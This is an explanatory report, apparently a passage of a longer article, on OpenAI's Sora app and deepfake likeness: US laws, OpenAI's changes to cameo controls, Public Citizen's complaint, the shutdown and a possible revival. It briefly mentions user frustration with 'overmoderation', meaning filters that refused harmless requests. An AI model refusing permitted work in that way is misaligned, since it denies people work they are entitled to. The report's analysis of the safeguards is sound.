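Unlike an app's settings, a law can bind every company and every user. In the United States, the oldest relevant protection is the right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their name, image or voice. It is state law, and *Forgiveness Before Permission* points out that most states, but not all, have some version of it. California has also required performers' consent for digital replicas since Governor Gavin Newsom signed a bill in 2024.

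Most people would struggle to show commercial use. Cranston would have a strong claim against a company that put his face in an advertisement without asking. But a pupil who makes a humiliating clip of a teacher isn't selling anything, so the teacher might have to rely on other claims, such as defamation. Any lawsuit also takes money and time, and the victim has to know whom to sue.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, a federal law signed in May 2025, is much quicker but narrower. It prohibits publishing "intimate visual depictions" of minors, or of adults who have not consented, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a request. When Ostrovsky described it in October 2025, enforcement was due to begin in May 2026. Sora closed in April, before its users could rely on the 48-hour rule, though the rule can still help people get sexual copies removed from other sites. The law would not have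 helped King's family, and it probably would not cover the video of Notopoulos looking pregnant, which was sexual only to people with that fetish.

The NO FAKES Act would go furthest, by giving everyone a federal right in their own voice and likeness. Platforms would have to remove deepfakes that the person shown had not licensed, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). Tech Times' *NO FAKES Act Heads to Senate Vote June 18* (2026) reported that platforms could be liable for up to $750,000 per work and would have to monitor for such material as well as respond to requests.

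The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the NO FAKES Act on 18 June 2026 (McDermott, *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage*, 2026). On 30 September, Senator Ted Cruz single-handedly blocked it on the Senate floor, reviving a long dispute over how to regulate AI with Marsha Blackburn, a fellow Republican and one of the bill's sponsors (Raw Story, *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor*, 2026).

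| Gap in Sora's controls | Right of publicity (most states) | TAKE IT DOWN Act (federal law) | NO FAKES Act (bill, blocked in September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living person shown without agreeing | Mainly commercial uses | Intimate images only | Yes |
| Dead person | Some states; 70 years in California | Not for videos like those of King | Yes in the 2025 version, for a limited period |
| Cameo recorded by an impostor | Mainly commercial uses | Intimate images only | Yes, for the resulting videos |
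| Copies on other platforms | Through a lawsuit | Intimate images, within 48 hours of a request | Yes, through removal by the platform |
| Videos made with another company's tool | Mainly commercial uses | Intimate images only | Yes |

Free speech would limit even the broadest of these laws. In August 2025, a federal judge struck down a California law against election deepfakes after Elon Musk's company X challenged it under the First Amendment. Jameson Spivack of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told TIME that this kind of legal risk is why lawmakers more often require labels than ban deepfakes. The 2025 version of the NO FAKES Act exempted news, commentary, satire and parody. Petersson's clip of Altman stealing a graphics card would have a fair chance of counting as satire, even if Altman had never opened his cameo. The King videos would be harder to classify because a user could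 call almost any insult a parody, and a court would have to decide case by case.

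## How did OpenAI change the controls before Sora closed?

OpenAI first changed Sora's rules five days after the launch. By March 2026, cameo owners had much more control over what strangers could show them doing, but over the same months OpenAI also began to accept photographs of people who had never recorded a cameo.

### Written restrictions

On Sunday 5 October 2025, Bill Peebles announced on X that owners could now write instructions limiting what other people made with their cameos. 9to5Mac quoted his examples: "don't put me in videos that involve political commentary" and "don't let me say this word". Owners typed these instructions into a "restrictions" box in the cameo's settings.

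Peebles wrote that many people wanted to make their cameos "available to everyone but retain control over how they're used". According to *OpenAI wasn’t expecting Sora’s copyright drama*, Altman said he had expected people to choose between a public and a private cameo, and had not foreseen how many would want something in between.

The same menu let owners add things to their videos. Thomas Dimson, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, explained these "preferences" with the example of a cap reading "#1 Ketchup Fan" that the owner would wear in every video, according to Mashable's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 adds tools to prevent unauthorized deepfakes* (2025). Mark Cuban used the idea commercially, to advertise his pharmacy.

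A ban on a particular word is easier to enforce than a ban on political commentary. Sora already transcribed each video's audio, so software could search the transcript for the word. Identifying political commentary takes judgement, because a clip of the cameo's owner thanking the mayor for mending a pothole might or might not count. Peebles said OpenAI would continue to "hillclimb" on the restrictions, meaning it would improve them in small, measured steps. *Sora provides better control over videos featuring your AI self* welcomed the new settings but predicted that somebody would find a way around them, as people already had with the watermark.

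Even if Sora obeyed every instruction, a cameo's owner still had to anticipate an unwanted scene and ban it before a stranger made it. Katie Notopoulos could have kept herself out of the pregnancy video by banning pregnant bellies, but few people would think to do that before seeing such a video.

Peebles also promised a clearer watermark. He acknowledged that users were frustrated by "overmoderation", meaning filters that refused harmless requests, but said OpenAI wanted to be careful "while the world is still adjusting to this new technology."

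### Pets, objects and invented people

On 29 October, OpenAI introduced character cameos, reusable figures made from a pet, an object or an invented persona. A user uploaded a few seconds of video, or reused an old Sora clip, then named the figure and described how it should behave. OpenAI's example, reported in Engadget's *OpenAI's character cameos will let you put pets and original personas*, was a green witch who speaks in rhymes when she casts spells. Each figure had its own permissions, and a user could make it available to everyone except particular groups of users, an option that human cameos had lacked at launch.

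eWeek's *OpenAI Brings Character Cameos to Sora* (2025) pointed out that people who disliked scanning their faces could now take part with a cat or a plush toy instead. It also quoted OpenAI's rule that character cameos were "for objects and animals only. They're not for real people." But the same release notes invited users to make a character from "an original persona dreamt up in Sora", and an invented persona can look exactly like a human being.

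Weatherbed asked in *OpenAI adds reusable ‘characters’ and video stitching to Sora* how Sora would tell an invented persona from a real person. OpenAI had not explained this, or said whether it would accept fictional people made with other companies' tools. The distinction mattered because character cameos did not require the head turns and random numbers. At launch, the cameo recording had been the only video that Sora accepted from users. Now someone could upload a clip of a colleague and claim she was an invented persona, and OpenAI's software would have to detect that she was real.

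A face alone doesn't show whether it belongs to a real person. Software can compare a clip with pictures of famous people, but it has no reference pictures of private people. OpenAI could have avoided this problem by accepting human personas only from Sora's own videos, since it kept tools for recognising those. Even then, a user might have described a colleague in a prompt closely enough to produce a near double.

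The same update added a leaderboard of the most-used cameos. Only owners who let many people use their faces were likely to appear on it, so OpenAI was encouraging people to open their cameos to others less than a month after giving them tools to limit how strangers used them.

### Why cameos became "characters"

The name changed because of a trademark dispute. Cameo, a service that sells personalised video messages from celebrities, sued OpenAI in October 2025, arguing that customers would confuse the two. OpenAI replied that nobody could claim "exclusive ownership over the word 'cameo.'" In November, a federal court in California temporarily barred OpenAI from using the word, and the company renamed the feature "characters", according to Particle.news' *Judge Blocks OpenAI From Using 'Cameo' for Sora Video Feature*.

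On 14 February 2026, Judge Eumi K. Lee granted a preliminary injunction that barred OpenAI from using the name "Cameo" while the trademark lawsuit continued. She found that Cameo was likely to win (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Blocked From Using 'Cameo' Name in Sora Trademark Lawsuit*, 2026). The court rejected OpenAI's argument that "cameo" merely described what the feature did (Mehta, *U.S. court bars OpenAI from using 'Cameo'*, 2026). OpenAI appealed, then dropped the appeal on 16 April because it was shutting Sora down (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Drops Appeal of 'Cameo' Trademark Ban After Sora Shutdown*, 2026).

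The orders concerned the name and did not change the permissions. They made OpenAI's later documents harder to follow, though, because "character" now meant both a living person's verified likeness and an object such as a stuffed animal.

### Public Citizen's demand

Public Citizen, the consumer group that had complained about fetish videos, thought better settings were not enough. On 11 November 2025, it sent a letter to OpenAI and Altman, and also to Congress, demanding that the company withdraw Sora 2 from the public. The group accused OpenAI of a "reckless disregard" for product safety, people's rights to their likeness and the stability of democracy (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2025, *OpenAI accused of ‘consistent and dangerous pattern’ rushing product to market*).

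J.B. Branch, who wrote the letter, said his biggest worry was democracy, because people remember the first video they see of an event even if it is fake. He also said women were facing harassment through fetish material that got past the ban on nudity. A few days earlier, 404 Media had reported a flood of Sora videos showing women being strangled.

Branch dismissed OpenAI's agreements with King's family and Bryan Cranston as "all well and good if you're famous". He thought the company gave in to a few influential people and apologised afterwards for "design choices that they can make before releasing."

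The complaint about fame is only partly fair, since every cameo owner could use the written restrictions, which came before either agreement. His complaint about timing is harder to answer, because OpenAI added the restrictions within five days of launch and probably could have had them ready at launch if it had thought them important. Its testers had already examined how people might misuse likenesses.

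OpenAI did not immediately respond when the Associated Press asked about the letter, but a spokesperson defended its "multiple guardrails" to CyberScoop. OpenAI did not withdraw the app, which it had released on Android the week before.

### Strict mode

In October, Peebles had promised owners "new ways" to stay in control. The most important was strict mode, which applied tighter limits without requiring the owner to write any. OpenAI introduced it sometime between that promise and 23 March 2026, and it was off by default.

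According to OpenAI's page about characters, strict mode restricted changes to the owner's appearance, avoided embarrassing or inappropriate scenes, and kept "core aspects" of the owner's identity, such as gender presentation or religion, broadly the same. The page is inconsistent about whose videos strict mode affected. It first describes tighter rules "for users you don't follow", then describes the protection as applying "no matter who's using your character."

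Limits on appearance could help where Willison had doubted that any classifier would, because strict mode only had to judge whether a video gave the owner a very different body, not recognise each fetish. It could therefore have blocked depictions of Notopoulos as pregnant, and probably the "inflation" videos too. For fetishes that don't involve changing the body, Sora would have to recognise the scene as embarrassing or inappropriate. A "giantess" video, for example, might show an ordinary woman beside a very small city.

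If the limits applied only to people the owner didn't follow, friends could still make the jokes that cameos were meant for. A couple could announce a pregnancy with each other's cameos, while strangers could not put either of them in a maternity dress. But following an account is a weak sign of trust, since someone might follow a comedian without wanting to appear in the comedian's jokes.

Strict mode was optional, and the people who most needed it, those who had opened their cameos without thinking about the risks, were the least likely to look for it. OpenAI could have turned it on by default for every public cameo and let public figures who wanted to be mocked, presumably including Altman, turn it off.

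### Downloads, blocking and reporting

By March 2026, OpenAI had also stopped anyone from downloading a draft that contained a cameo. Suppose Ben makes a degrading video of Ana and never posts it. If he can download the draft, Ana's ability to delete it gives her little protection, because he may already have saved a copy. Under the later rule, he had to publish the video before downloading it, and Ana and other users might then see it and report it.

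Published videos with a cameo always carried a watermark. ChatGPT Pro subscribers could download a clip without one only if it contained no one else's cameo. OpenAI had also added the creator's name to many of the moving watermarks. This made it easier to find out who was responsible for a clip that had spread to TikTok, but did nothing to stop watermark removers.

OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), published on 23 March, describes two smaller improvements. Blocking an account now also prevented that person from using the blocker's cameo. The launch version of the post mentioned blocking only for profiles and direct messages, so a harassed owner might have had to block someone and then separately revoke their access. Users could also report a character, where the earlier post listed only videos, profiles and comments. This would have helped victims of impostors, who could now report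 the false cameo as well as each video made with it.

### Photographs of other people

At launch, users could turn an uploaded photograph into a video, a feature called image-to-video, only if the photograph had no people in it, Axios reported. OpenAI relaxed that rule in early 2026. On 26 January, the APIYI Team's *Sora 2 Character Creation New Rules* (2026), a blog post by a company that resells access to AI models, still described a complete ban on pictures with faces. By 23 March, OpenAI was letting people make videos "from photos of family and friends".

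Uploaders had to formally declare that the people in the picture had consented. Users had ticked a similar box since the launch, but now that Sora accepted pictures of people, this declaration was OpenAI's only evidence of their consent.

| | Cameo | Uploaded photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Who stated that the person agreed | The person shown | The uploader |
| Evidence | A live recording with head turns and random numbers | A declaration |
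| Who could use the likeness | Users the owner had chosen | Anyone with a photograph who made the declaration |
| Could the person shown see drafts? | Yes | OpenAI described no way to do so |
| How to stop further videos | Revoke access or block the user | Report each video after finding it |
| Filters | Extra filters, plus optional strict mode | Stricter than for cameos, and stricter again for children |

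OpenAI tried to make up for the weaker evidence with filters that it promised were stricter than the rules for cameos, though it did not list what they blocked. It also promised that these videos would always carry a watermark when shared. AI Engineering's *Sora Now Allows Real‑Person Photo Uploads for Video Generation*, an undated blog post, says that Sora also "stylised" the results, apparently altering faces slightly so that they were not exact copies. The blogger tried the feature and found that only a small fraction of uploads got through, which fits OpenAI's description but is only one person's test.

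There was a reasonable case for the change. Under the launch rules, a grandmother who might be delighted to see her wedding photograph move would have had to record a cameo first, even if she had no smartphone. AI Engineering attributed the decision to competition from Seedance 2.0, a video model from ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok. OpenAI spoke of "creative expression and connection", and both explanations could be true.

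But the change weakened revocation, because a user who had lost access to a cameo could try again with a photograph. Suppose Ana has revoked Ben's access. Ben finds a holiday picture of her, ticks the box and asks Sora to animate it. If the filters don't block the video, Ana gets none of the rights she would have had over a cameo video.

OpenAI could have caught Ben by comparing uploaded photographs with the faces in its cameo recordings and applying each owner's permissions to any match. Its post does not describe doing this. Such a check would not have helped people who had never used Sora, and running face recognition on everybody's family pictures would have created privacy problems.

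The stricter filters would have stopped the crudest abuse of photographs. But the uploader's honesty was still the main safeguard against mild, plausible deception, such as a clip of a married man having dinner with another woman.

### The shutdown

OpenAI had little time to learn how the new rule worked. On 24 March 2026, the day after its post about photographs, it announced that it would close Sora. The app and website shut on 26 April. OpenAI scheduled the API, which had never offered cameos, to close on 24 September.

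OpenAI reportedly closed Sora for commercial reasons. According to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app*, Sora used a great deal of computing power when all the leading AI companies were short of it, and OpenAI wanted to focus on business products as competition from Anthropic and Google grew. The app had reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT, but by January downloads had fallen 45%. OpenAI kept the research team, which would work on simulating the physical world for robotics.

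The closure also ended an agreement with Disney, which had planned to license more than 200 of its characters for AI videos and invest $1 billion in OpenAI. According to Axios' source, no money had changed hands.

After the closure, nobody could make new videos with a cameo owner's likeness in the app. OpenAI also promised to "permanently delete any data associated with your use of Sora", which should include the recordings of faces and voices. It gave no date, but said deletion would follow a final period for exporting data, if it could offer one.

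Users could export the content they had created. It is unclear from the instructions whether the export included drafts showing other people, which the app had not let anyone download. If it did, Ben could have kept copies of those drafts after leaving Sora, and OpenAI's promise of deletion could not have covered them.

### A possible return

Sora may come back in another form. In September 2026, The Information's *Jeffrey Katzenberg Teams Up with Former OpenAI Sora Head* reported that Katzenberg, a veteran Hollywood executive, and Peebles were starting a company to train video models for film-makers. The following month, The Information reported that OpenAI planned to revive Sora.

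智东西's *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026), a Chinese summary of the October report, says that OpenAI was negotiating with the start-up founded by Katzenberg, Peebles and Sujay Jaswa, a former finance chief of Dropbox. The start-up would adapt Sora and sell it as professional software or a service, and OpenAI would receive shares in return. Neither company had commented publicly. They had not settled whether the start-up would get the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training and needs to run.

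The weights alone would not restore the cameo controls, because OpenAI stored people's permissions outside the model and used separate programs to check prompts and finished videos. A company that received only the weights would have to build its own system to check whether the people in its films had agreed to appear.
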